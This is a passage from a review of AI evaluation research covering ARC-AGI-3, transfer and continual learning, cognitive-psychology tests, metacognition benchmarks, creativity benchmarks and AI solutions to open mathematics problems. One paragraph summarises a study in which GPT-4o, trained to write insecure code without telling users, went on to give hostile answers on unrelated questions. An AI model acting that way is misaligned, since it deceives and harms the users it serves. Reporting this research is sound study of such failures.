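Memorisation can't explain the later scores, since the semi-private games are unpublished and deliberately unlike the public ones. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The test's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra made up a shorthand for each game and used it to note where objects were and which steps remained.

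That efficiency is only in the number of actions. The scoring rule doesn't count computation, so a system can replace trial and error with a great deal of computing. The adapted run at Astra's highest reasoning setting cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

Skill at the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. The new version therefore measures something that the old one missed, though researchers disagree about what. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the scores depend more on perception than on planning. The designers reject this, citing the game that Opus 4.6 could play with the Duke harness. *DiG-bench*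 (2026) tried to separate perception from planning by rebuilding five games as short strings of text, but the copies were inexact because some of the games' logic is spatial.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (November 2026) found that neither model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its employees.

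### Transfer from one subject to another

Companies train models heavily on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether this training improves other abilities. They gave tasks in science, coding, planning and following instructions to more than 20 openly available models that developers had trained further for reasoning. Most models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to these other tasks.

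Those models differed in many ways, so the group also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the answer is right. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while those trained on worked solutions often lost general abilities.

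Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. A model that learns from its own attempts tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does, while training on someone else's worked solutions can move it much further away. In their experiments, models forgot more when training had shifted their output on the new task further.

Transfer can also occur between less similar tasks. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model then did better on mathematics questions with pictures, although the game training contained no equations or diagrams. Its earlier training had included plenty of mathematics, so the games may have taught it to make better use of what it had already learned.

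Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) report a less welcome case of transfer in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. This did not happen when the training examples included a legitimate reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. The model had transferred a disposition rather than a skill, which a coding test would have missed.

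### Learning in context, in notes and in weights

Experiments on continual learning give very different results depending on where the system stores what it learns. Most of the experiments below used models from 2025 or earlier, so their exact scores are out of date.

Learning in the context window doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't damage older skills, but the gains end with the conversation. In one demanding test, a model is given a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and asked to translate. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, 2025) separated the book's example sentences from its explanations of grammar and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples.

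Models can retain what they learn for longer by keeping notes. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems one after another and keep a file of useful methods, without seeing the correct answers. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 10% to 99% after it discovered that a short program could find the solution and saved that program. The gain on later problems was large, but those problems were all of the same kind.

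Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that play ARC-AGI-3 using an open model on a single graphics card, without training its weights on the test games. They try out ideas in short bursts of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the context window fills up. The best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits the combination of many design choices, so this score doesn't show how much the files contributed.

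Notes can also do harm. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that agents tend to copy their actions from similar past cases, including their mistakes. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents sequences of related tasks with databases, operating systems and knowledge graphs. Showing them their earlier successes had limited benefit because much of that record was irrelevant and took up space in the context window.

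Models forget the most when training changes their weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts by three methods and tested it on general-knowledge questions it could previously answer. When they updated all the weights, its score on the old questions fell by 89%. When they trained only a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. The third method used a model with a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method, the model learned the new facts equally well, and its score on the old questions fell by 11%.

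In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own study material about a passage and train on that material. The model then correctly answered 47.0% of questions about the passage from memory, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages one after another, it gradually did worse on the earlier ones.

TRACE, a test introduced in 2023, trains a model on eight sets of tasks in sequence and checks whether it loses older abilities. In the TRACE experiments, the score of one version of Llama 2 on the GSM8K math word problems fell from 28.8% to 2%. None of the three companies that Mineault and colleagues audited had reported results on TRACE.

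### Distant subjects and longer periods

Researchers had tests for learning to learn before language models became dominant. Meta-World (2019) has a simulated robot arm practise up to 45 tasks, such as opening a drawer, and then measures how quickly it learns five new ones. The methods of the time struggled to learn even ten tasks together. In Alchemy (2021), an agent uses potions to make stones more valuable. The chemistry changes every round but always follows the same underlying principles. An agent that grasped these principles would need fewer experiments each round, but strong agents failed to grasp them.

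ARC-AGI-3 could revive this kind of test, because it has many unfamiliar games and counts the actions taken in each. At present it scores every game separately. Testers could let a system keep its notes from one game to the next, give it the games in different random orders, and see whether it takes fewer actions in later games. They would also need to test a second copy without notes for comparison.

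In most experiments on transfer between distant subjects, researchers change a model's weights and then give it a standard exam. They seldom test whether an agent learns a job such as planning hospital rotas faster after spending weeks on another, such as handling insurance claims. They also do not usually measure how much practice the earlier job saves, which the training-time formula of Bieger and colleagues requires.

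The test periods are also short. Frieder's agents had nine hours, and ARC Prize's human players had 90 minutes. Frequent releases also make it difficult to test commercial models over months. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. Testers could avoid this problem by using an open model, whose weights they can store and keep unchanged throughout the test.

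## Experiments on attention, self-monitoring and handling several goals

Psychologists test attention and executive functions with simple tasks that contain one obstacle, such as a misleading word or a rule that changes. They compare a person's results with and without the obstacle to see how well the person deals with it. Researchers have rewritten many of these tasks for language models, and the models' scores depend a lot on how the tasks were rewritten.

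### Naming the colour and ignoring the word

In one kind of trial in the Stroop task, a person sees the word RED in blue ink and has to say "blue". Most adults read so automatically that "red" comes to mind first, and they have to hold it back. In an easier kind, the word BLUE appears in blue ink, so reading the word also gives the right answer. The difference in errors or reaction time between the two kinds of trial shows how much the word interferes.

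The flanker task is similar. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) describes a version in which the letters X and C mean "press the first key" and B and V mean "press the second". The person has to respond only to the middle letter, so the correct response to BBCBB is the first key, even though the other four letters mean "press the second". In a go/no-go task, the person presses a button when one colour appears and does nothing when another does.

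Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open-weight models and compared the results with published human data. Their Stroop task replaces the ink colour with a colour label next to the word. In their 2-back task, the model reads letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two places earlier. In the sequence G, V, g, the correct answer for the final g is "match", because capitalisation doesn't matter.

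| Task | Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop | Extra errors when word and colour conflict | 5 points | 37 points | 9 points |
| Flanker | Extra errors when the neighbours conflict | 6 points | 13 points | 16 points |
| Go/no-go | Responses when there should be none | 21% | 25% | 0% |
| 2-back | False matches on ordinary letters | 7% | 33% | 42% |

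When word and colour conflicted, the models answered with the word 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The nine largest models, with 27 billion parameters or more, came much closer to people, and the remaining difference could be chance. Size did not help on the 2-back task. Only three models did well on it, and all three reason before they answer, though the largest has just 14 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which also reason before they answer.

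Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) reported in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* that the leading models of the time failed the Stroop task as the list of words got longer. They concluded that the models' attention mechanism lacks executive control. PsyPost's *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test* presents this as a sign that AI lacks something necessary for AGI. The experiment is good evidence of a weakness with long lists, but the conclusion about the mechanism goes beyond that evidence. The largest models in CogBattery use the same basic mechanism and were only slightly worse than people at naming the colour of single words.

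Models that can see images can do the task with real coloured words. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a test with 100 images, in 90 of which the word and colour conflicted. One model named the right colour in 31.1% of the conflicting images when told to ignore the written word, and in 60.0% when given shorter instructions that didn't mention the word. Mentioning the word may have drawn the model toward it. A tester who used only one set of instructions would have judged the model's attention very differently depending on which set they chose.

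A low score can also have nothing to do with attention. In *What Color Is the Text?* (2025), models did badly even when the word didn't conflict with the colour. The test used 59 colour names, including "denim" and "glaucous". Three models scored below 12% on plain patches of these colours, but two of them scored between 91% and 100% on 11 basic colours. Those two could see the colours but called denim "blue".

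### A sorting rule that changes without notice

The Wisconsin card-sorting task tests cognitive flexibility. Suppose four cards lie on the table: one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player has to match a card with two red crosses to one of the four, without being told that the rule is to match by shape.

The player tries matching by colour and places the card with the red triangle. The tester says "wrong". The next card has four green triangles, and the player tries number, which is wrong too. Only shape is left, and the player gets the next five cards right. The tester then changes the rule to number without saying so. The player's next match by shape is wrong, and they have to give up a rule that has just worked five times. Psychologists call sticking with the old rule *perseveration*.

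*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) gave this task to ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A player completes a rule by giving five correct answers in a row, and the score for that rule is five divided by the number of guesses the player needed. The player above needed seven guesses for the first rule, so the score is 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71. A perfect 1 is rare because players usually guess wrong at least once when the rule changes. Eleven people averaged 0.78.

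The models did better on card sorting than on the battery's two other tests, and several reached the human range. An earlier study by Hao and colleagues also found that models match or exceed people on this task. When the cards were pictures, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. They drifted away from it or went back to a rule the tester had already called wrong.

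In another test, spatial working memory, a token is hidden in one of eight boxes. The player opens boxes until they find it, and then it moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. A good player never reopens a box that can't contain the token. Some models did very badly when they saw the boxes only as pictures, and their results were erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description to the pictures.

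Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the boxes, whereas models struggle to use information that is already in front of them. But the text contained no information that wasn't in the pictures, so GPT-5 may simply have been reading the pictures badly. The researchers tried to separate these explanations by type of error. Weaker models more often named boxes that don't exist, which suggests a problem with reading, while the best models more often reopened boxes they should have ruled out. The error types don't settle the question, because a model that misreads a picture may also reopen the wrong box.

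### Human tests and machine memory

People find many of these tasks hard because they can hold only a few things in mind. A language model has the whole exchange in its context window, so it may pass a test without the ability that people need for it.

In CogBattery, for example, models got 75% right when repeating nine digits and people got 33%, because the digits were still there for the models to copy. When repeating just three digits backwards, models got 61% and people 96%. In another task, people hear a list of 16 words several times and remember more each time, starting from about seven. The models started at 13.5 words and didn't improve because they had the list in view throughout, so the task didn't measure their learning or retention.

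The same problem affects the go/no-go task, on which the nine largest models made no false responses. People press the button by mistake because they are hurrying and have got used to pressing it. The text version has no deadline and no button, so it gives the model little habit to suppress, and a perfect score is weak evidence that the model could suppress one. In 2025, Momentè and colleagues found no suitable test of inhibitory control for language models. Several now exist, but it is doubtful whether the text go/no-go task measures this ability.

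Haznitrama and colleagues reply that working memory involves both holding information and using it. With a record of earlier moves, the player doesn't have to hold the information but still has to use it. In card sorting, the record never contains the rule, so a model has to work it out from the feedback, as a person does.

Their human results support this reply for card sorting. With a record of their moves, people improved only from 0.78 to 0.84, so most of the difficulty must come from something other than remembering those moves. The reply is weaker for the boxes, where people improved from 0.90 to 0.98 with a record, so the task is almost trivial for them once they no longer have to remember anything.

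The 2-back results also show that a good memory isn't enough. Most models reported matches that weren't there, even though all the earlier letters were in view. But the models may have misunderstood the task. Hou and colleagues cite work by Hu and Lewis which found that misunderstanding can explain failures on similar tasks.

Another reply is that only the result matters. Burnell and colleagues define abilities by what a system achieves, so a machine with no tendency to respond to the word would count as good at ignoring it. This is reasonable, but the test must then include something that does draw the machine toward a wrong answer. For a language model, that might be a famous riddle with one detail changed so that the familiar answer is wrong.

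Researchers can also check whether tests of the same ability agree with each other. Hou and colleagues sorted their 13 tasks into five psychological categories, such as cognitive control and working memory, and used a model's scores on the other tasks in a category to help predict its score on each one. They then tried every possible way of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about 15% of the 600,600 groupings predicted scores at least as well as the psychological one. So there is no good evidence that the text versions of Stroop and flanker measure a shared ability in models. A model's Stroop score may not predict whether it can find the cancellation date in a long contract.

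### Saying how sure you are, and acting on it

In most experiments on metacognition, a model reports how confident it is. In CogBattery, models and people answered the same general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. The models got 66% right with an average confidence of 86%, 20 percentage points too high. People got 72% right with an average confidence of 79%, 7 points too high.

A person can be overconfident on average and still know which of their answers are more likely to be wrong. To measure this, testers pick one right and one wrong answer at random and check whether the right one was given with more confidence. It was in 71% of pairs for people and 57% for the models, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The nine largest models reached about 69%.

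The researchers then measured the probability each model gave its answer before writing it. In the 41 models where they could measure this well, the probabilities picked out the right answer about 76% of the time, slightly better than people's stated confidence. These models contained useful information about when they were likely to be wrong, but most of it was missing from the confidence they stated.

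*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares 18 models with three groups of people on 15 functions. Models tended to lag behind people in metacognition and self-awareness, and scores on some of these functions did not rise in step with the models' overall scores. Scaling up a model may therefore improve these functions less than its overall score.

Confidence is useful only if it changes what a system does. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, suggests using bets to find out whether a model acts on its confidence. Suppose a model wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it declines to answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected gain from answering is

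*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 3 = 4*p* − 3

This is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. A model that answers therefore behaves as if it were more than 75% sure, whatever confidence it states. By changing the stakes, testers can narrow down the confidence it acts on. The calculation assumes that the model acts to maximise its expected winnings, regardless of risk.

CogBattery has a simpler bet, in which models classified strings of letters and wagered one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same wager. One of them, Gemma 3 27B, was right 87% of the time and always wagered low. The test was mostly measuring a preference for a label rather than the use of confidence. When CogBattery repeated it with the wagers labelled A and B, and then with the labels swapped, 30 of the 51 models tested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever wager it stood for.

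In a post promoting FINAL Bench, another metacognition test, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, its makers report a gap between what models say and what they do. Nine models averaged 0.69 for expressing uncertainty and 0.30 for correcting their errors. The comparison is fair only if the two scales are equally strict. By contrast, Hou and colleagues cite an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which some models did use their confidence to decide when not to answer.

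Metacognition has a growing number of tests, but *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, still finds it under-represented among benchmarks. The harder problem is showing that the new tests measure metacognition. Oliveira (2026) is unusually careful about this in *The Metacognitive Probe*, where he describes his five tests as measures of whether confidence matches correctness and says they are not a validated scale of metacognition.

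### The 2026 hackathon

Google DeepMind tried to fill some of these gaps with a public contest for new tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest had five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes, with $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to build and run their tests.

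Turn Bench, by zxsimon and a partner, won a prize in the executive functions track. It consists of short games with simple rules. In the farm games, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, and the player may need a new strategy. In one game, Claude Haiku had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It called this a "critical mistake", then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. A test of stated confidence would not have shown that the model recognised its error but failed to act on it.

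In the battle games, the player has three creatures and must discover which opponents each one beats. The open model Qwen3-30B found the best pairing on its third turn but kept testing the others. It settled on a pairing around turn 13, after the game had reversed the strengths, and didn't look for a new one. Five people who tried the games found them easy.

These cases show how a model fails, which a single score would not, but they don't show how often. Five people are also too few for a human baseline. zxsimon acknowledges that different instructions might have produced better play, and that there is no evidence yet that good play predicts good work on real tasks.

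GAUGE, a test by Eros GenAI of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, won one of the $25,000 prizes, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article is mainly about another winner, which commenters on the forum Hacker News called "blatant AI slop". They complained that a contest about measuring intelligence had rewarded an entry that a machine had evidently written. The article is an opinion piece that also recommends software products, and it doesn't examine the entry. A machine can write a valid test, so the complaint proves little about the test's quality, but it does raise the question of how closely the judges checked whether the entries measured what they were supposed to.

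*Prajna-Bench* (raman369ai, 2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items each. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. Another entry, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (Lothian), tested planning by having models assign employees to shifts. A standard program can compute the best possible schedule, so each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The average score fell from 81.5 on small schedules to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots. The score of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8.

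The models' performance broke down as the schedules grew, but difficulty with planning may not be the only reason. A model that has to write out thousands of assignments can also lose track of them. A person with this job would use scheduling software, so the result is little evidence of how well an agent with such software would do.

DeepMind and Kaggle have continued this kind of contest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon in November on whether language models are reliable, along with a test of 544 prompts.

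### Several goals at once

Some of the tests above cover parts of multi-goal learning. Turn Bench comes closest, because the goal changes during the game and the player has to give up a plan. But the player pursues the goals one at a time and never has to trade them off. Lothian's schedules have to meet many requirements together, but the scoring rule fixes in advance what counts as the best schedule, so the model doesn't have to rank them by importance.

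In operation span, a CogBattery task, the player has to judge whether equations are correct and also remember letters. Models recalled 58% of the letters and people 76%. The gap disappeared among models that could do a short version of the task, so much of it probably came from models that couldn't do the basic task. Models did worse on the harder version of the box game, which has two tokens to find at the same time. That version also has 12 boxes instead of eight, so the second token may not be the cause.

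None of these tasks measures how a system learns to balance goals. A more direct test could give a customer-service agent three goals: speed, customer satisfaction and low refunds. Testers would train a separate copy on each goal and a fourth on all three, then compare how much practice each copy needs. They would then tell the agent that refunds now matter less and check whether its replies change to match. They would also have to report the results for each goal separately, since an agent could save money on refunds by driving customers away.

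## Experiments on creativity

Researchers have proposed hundreds of creativity tests for AI systems, although critics often list creativity among the abilities that nobody tests. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, for example, place it in the "uncharted territories" of AI evaluation. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) screened 3,101 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found 497 separate creativity benchmarks. They later set aside 65 of these as general tests of language or vision, leaving 432.

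The gap is therefore in adoption and validity. Most of these benchmarks have their own prompts, scoring rules and selection of models, so nobody can combine their results. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* that the best-known benchmarks for language models have verifiable answers, which most creative work lacks.

### Unusual uses for a brick

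In the alternate uses task, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford introduced in the 1950s, test takers list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object. For a brick, a test taker might suggest building a wall, holding a door open, and grinding it into powder to make red pigment. Claude Opus 4.7 actually gave the last of these answers.

Human raters might give the wall 1 out of 5 for originality and the pigment 4, and rate all three answers as useful. A cheaper method uses a program that represents the meaning of "brick" and of each answer as a list of numbers and measures the distance between them. The wall might score 0.3, the door 0.5 and the pigment 0.7, but a nonsensical answer such as "use it to apologise to a Tuesday" could score 0.9. Programs trained on human ratings are better, and *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) mentions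 one whose scores correlate at 0.81 with those of human raters.

Testers also have to choose whether to compare players by their average or best score. The player above averages 0.5 and has a best score of 0.7. A second player with three answers at 0.6 has a higher average but a lower best score. In *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, chatbots had higher average scores than people. Their best answers were also better at first, but that lead was no longer significant after the researchers changed the original instructions and time limit, which they thought had put people at a disadvantage. Choices like these help explain why studies comparing people and models on such tasks contradict each other.

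The task may also be easier for models for reasons unrelated to creativity. *CREATE* (2026) notes that the task strains people's working memory but not a model's, and that the standard objects often appear in training data. A model may therefore have read thousands of uses for a brick before the test.

### Words that are far apart

The divergent association task asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program takes the first seven valid words and averages the distance in meaning across all 21 pairs. "Cat, dog, hamster" would score low and "cat, justice, volcano" high. People's scores on this task correlate with their scores on alternate uses and stay fairly stable when they take it again.

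*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 outperformed people on this task. But *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared models with a program that drew nouns at random from a dictionary, and no family of models beat it. Most families scored higher when simply told to maximise their score on the test.

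A test doesn't measure creativity in machines if a random word generator can get the top score. It may still measure creativity in people, who probably can't produce truly random words. The random generator's success also makes it hard to interpret the results of *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, which gave the same test to 35 models of very different sizes.

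Nakajima and colleagues fixed the test by adding a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue, so random words fail. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". Smaller model families often did best on this version, while more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and varied less.

### Judging stories and research ideas

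To measure creativity in stories, researchers usually ask experts to rate each story independently, either by their own sense of what is creative or against a list of criteria, and then average the ratings. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which models wrote fluent short stories that scored lower than people's stories on novelty, surprise and diversity.

Beaty and colleagues compared human raters with an AI judge on 718 short stories, each required to include three given words. The table shows average creativity ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

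| Writer | Human raters | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.93 | 3.09 |
| GPT-3 | 2.85 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4 | 2.94 | 3.92 |

The human raters saw almost no difference between people's stories and GPT-4's, but the GPT judge rated GPT-4's 0.83 points higher. When an AI judge is used to compare people with models, the result may therefore mostly reflect the judge's preferences.

Tests of research ideas often use blinding. Testers collect proposals on the same topics from researchers and from models, put them in the same format, remove the names, and ask specialists to rate their novelty and feasibility. Blinding keeps a judge from marking an idea down because a machine wrote it. But the ratings are still predictions, and a new battery that specialists rate as original and feasible may not work when someone tries to build it.

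Other designs test invention more directly. In *AlienBench* (2026), models imagine a new example of a known category, and a panel of judges scores the results. One of the problem-solving tasks that Beaty and colleagues use is to open a stuck metal drawer with a choice of objects that includes an ice cube tray, a paint roller and a pair of pajamas.

### Combining dozens of tests

AGC-Bench combines 78 existing datasets, of which 67 use only text and 11 also use images. Beaty and colleagues ran 83 models from 2024 to 2026 on the text datasets, with up to 50 items from each. The datasets cover brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humor. Claude Opus 4.7 came first overall, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but no model led in every area. Newer models have since replaced all three.

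For the datasets that need a judge, they used three language models, two of which rated each answer. They then corrected for leniency. In simplified form, the chance that a judge gives an answer at least a certain mark is

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*q* − *s*)))

Here *q* is the quality of the answer, with 0 as the average, *s* is the judge's severity, and *a* is how sharply the judge separates good answers from bad ones. When *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, a judge with a severity of 0, roughly that of Gemini 3 Flash, gives the answer the mark 62% of the time. A judge with a severity of −0.9, roughly that of GPT-4.1 mini, does so 80% of the time. The method infers quality from the marks, so high marks from a lenient judge count for less.

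The correction barely changed the ranking of the models. It can remove only the differences between judges, so if all three prefer the way AI systems write, that preference stays in the scores.

Beaty and colleagues then applied factor analysis to the models' scores in the six areas and found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance. A model that was good at jokes was usually also good at metaphors and scientific ideas. The factor appeared both in the datasets scored by formula and in those scored by AI judges, so neither kind of scoring alone produced it.

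The factor could simply reflect general capability, since general factors are common in AI scores. To check, the researchers removed the part of each score that a reasoning test made of letter puzzles could predict, and one factor still explained 76.8% of the variance. But the puzzles are a narrow test of reasoning. The overall creativity score correlated at 0.55 with the puzzles and at 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and agents. The check didn't remove what creativity scores share with that broader index.

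The scoring rules are another reason for doubt. For 58 of the 78 datasets, the main score comes from a formula, such as exact match or word overlap with a reference answer. This works for a riddle with one clever solution, but on a more open task it rewards a model for giving the expected answer rather than an original one.

### Asking a model to be creative

Beaty and colleagues also ran experiments on a separate set of five tasks: alternate uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphors and short stories. They had 18 models answer each item twice, once when told to be creative and once when told to be effective. Scores were higher with the instruction to be creative, by an average of 1.40 times the standard deviation of the gains. Switching on reasoning in ten other models raised scores by an average of only 0.34 times the standard deviation of the gains.

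They conclude that the test responds to creativity more than to reasoning. However, the scoring on these five tasks measures novelty and variety by distance in meaning, and a model told to be creative will naturally give more unusual answers. A panel of judges accepted 99.4% of the answers as valid, so almost none were nonsense, but a valid answer isn't necessarily useful. The experiment is good evidence that the score responds to originality, but weaker evidence that it measures creativity as a whole.

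Eighty models and 201 people attempted the same five tasks. The best person scored 0.65 and the best model, a version of Kimi K2, scored 0.53. Models were also more consistent from task to task than people, for whom skill at writing metaphors was a less reliable sign of skill at design problems.

The results were very different when an AI judge trained by Beaty and colleagues marked the same answers out of 50. Models averaged 33.5 and people 22.1. Instructions that warned the judge about its bias reduced the gap from 11.4 points to 7.4, but they also revealed whether a person or a machine had written each answer, so the marking was no longer blind. The best person may lead even if models do better on average, but the size of any lead depends on the judge.

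Individual models also ranked differently on the two tests. Among the 80 models that took both, Ministral 8B ranked 69th on the 67 datasets and third on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 14th on the datasets and last on the five tasks. A buyer choosing the more creative of these two models would pick a different one depending on which test they used.

### When everyone gets the same idea

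Scoring answers one at a time doesn't show whether a system gives many people the same answer. A café name that a judge would call original on its own is no longer original if a chatbot gives it to 200 of the 500 café owners who ask for one.

Patel and colleagues gave open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and measured how much answers from different makers' models differed. On the alternate uses task, the average distance between answers fell from about 0.50 among the oldest models to below 0.40 among the newest. On 100 everyday requests, such as brainstorming and creative writing, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers took one answer per model for each prompt, and changes in the length or layout of answers could account for some of the fall. Still, switching to another company's chatbot now seems to add less variety than it did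 in 2023.

*Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out only bad ideas, using college admissions essays, alternative uses for objects and solutions to a problem between people. It compared the human answers least like GPT-5-mini's with more typical human answers on nine measures of their quality or of the writer's academic record. The unusual answers did better on five measures, including the creativity of the essays, and about equally well on the other four. In a further test, the uses people suggested for a brick that were least like those of 66 models received higher ratings for originality.

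People who had GPT-4's help thinking of uses for a fork came up with a narrower range of ideas than people who worked alone.

Moon and colleagues also found a flaw in automatic creativity scores. Human essays that went further beyond the common ideas got clearly higher scores, but there was almost no such link among AI essays. The researchers suggest that models vary their wording enough to earn high scores while repeating the same few ideas. To detect this repetition, a benchmark has to compare each answer with many others.

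One of their examples of an uncommon use for a brick is breaking it up to make dye, which is nearly the same as Claude's idea about pigment. So a model can sometimes come up with an unusual idea, but whether the idea counts as rare depends on whose answers the tester compares it with.

### Open problems in mathematics

Some of the best evidence about creativity in AI comes from outside any test, in solutions to famous open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians have searched for such solutions for years, so any they haven't seen before is new, and they can check whether it is right. They can therefore judge its novelty and quality without relying on taste.

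djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. By early December 2026, 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, fell on November 20 to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked with the company's internal models.

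Models might have found these solutions without much creativity, for example by remembering them. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Gemini answered one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions by finding a forgotten remark in a 1981 paper. But solutions to the most discussed problems in mathematics are unlikely to have gone unnoticed in old papers.

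Another possibility is that AI systems mainly look for counterexamples. A single case can refute a general claim, and a computer can sometimes find one by trying a huge number of candidates. djbinder found no support for this. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports a similar share, 78 of 372, for the problems in a large release by OpenAI in October. The share is only a rough guide to creativity, because a counterexample can require a brilliant construction and a general proof can be routine.

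OpenAI's model produced a full or partial solution for roughly 9% of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI tried. The typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues think rules out huge teams of agents for most of the results. There is no human baseline, because nobody has given mathematicians the same problems and the same amount of time.

Mathematicians disagree about how original the ideas are. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both use a trick from his own work, replacing a geometric object with a construction from a different field. They apply it to problems that he considers as far apart as possible, which shows both creativity by combination and far transfer. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Leech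 and colleagues are less sure about one of the most important results, a major step toward the Riemann hypothesis. The paper on that result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Human mathematicians also combine existing methods, so this doesn't separate machines from people. A rarer kind of creativity changes how a field thinks, for example by introducing a concept that lets people ask new questions. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't measure it well, and solving problems from an existing list isn't clear evidence of it either. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, points out that mathematicians must also work out which conjectures are worth making. In OpenAI's release, people had already done this.

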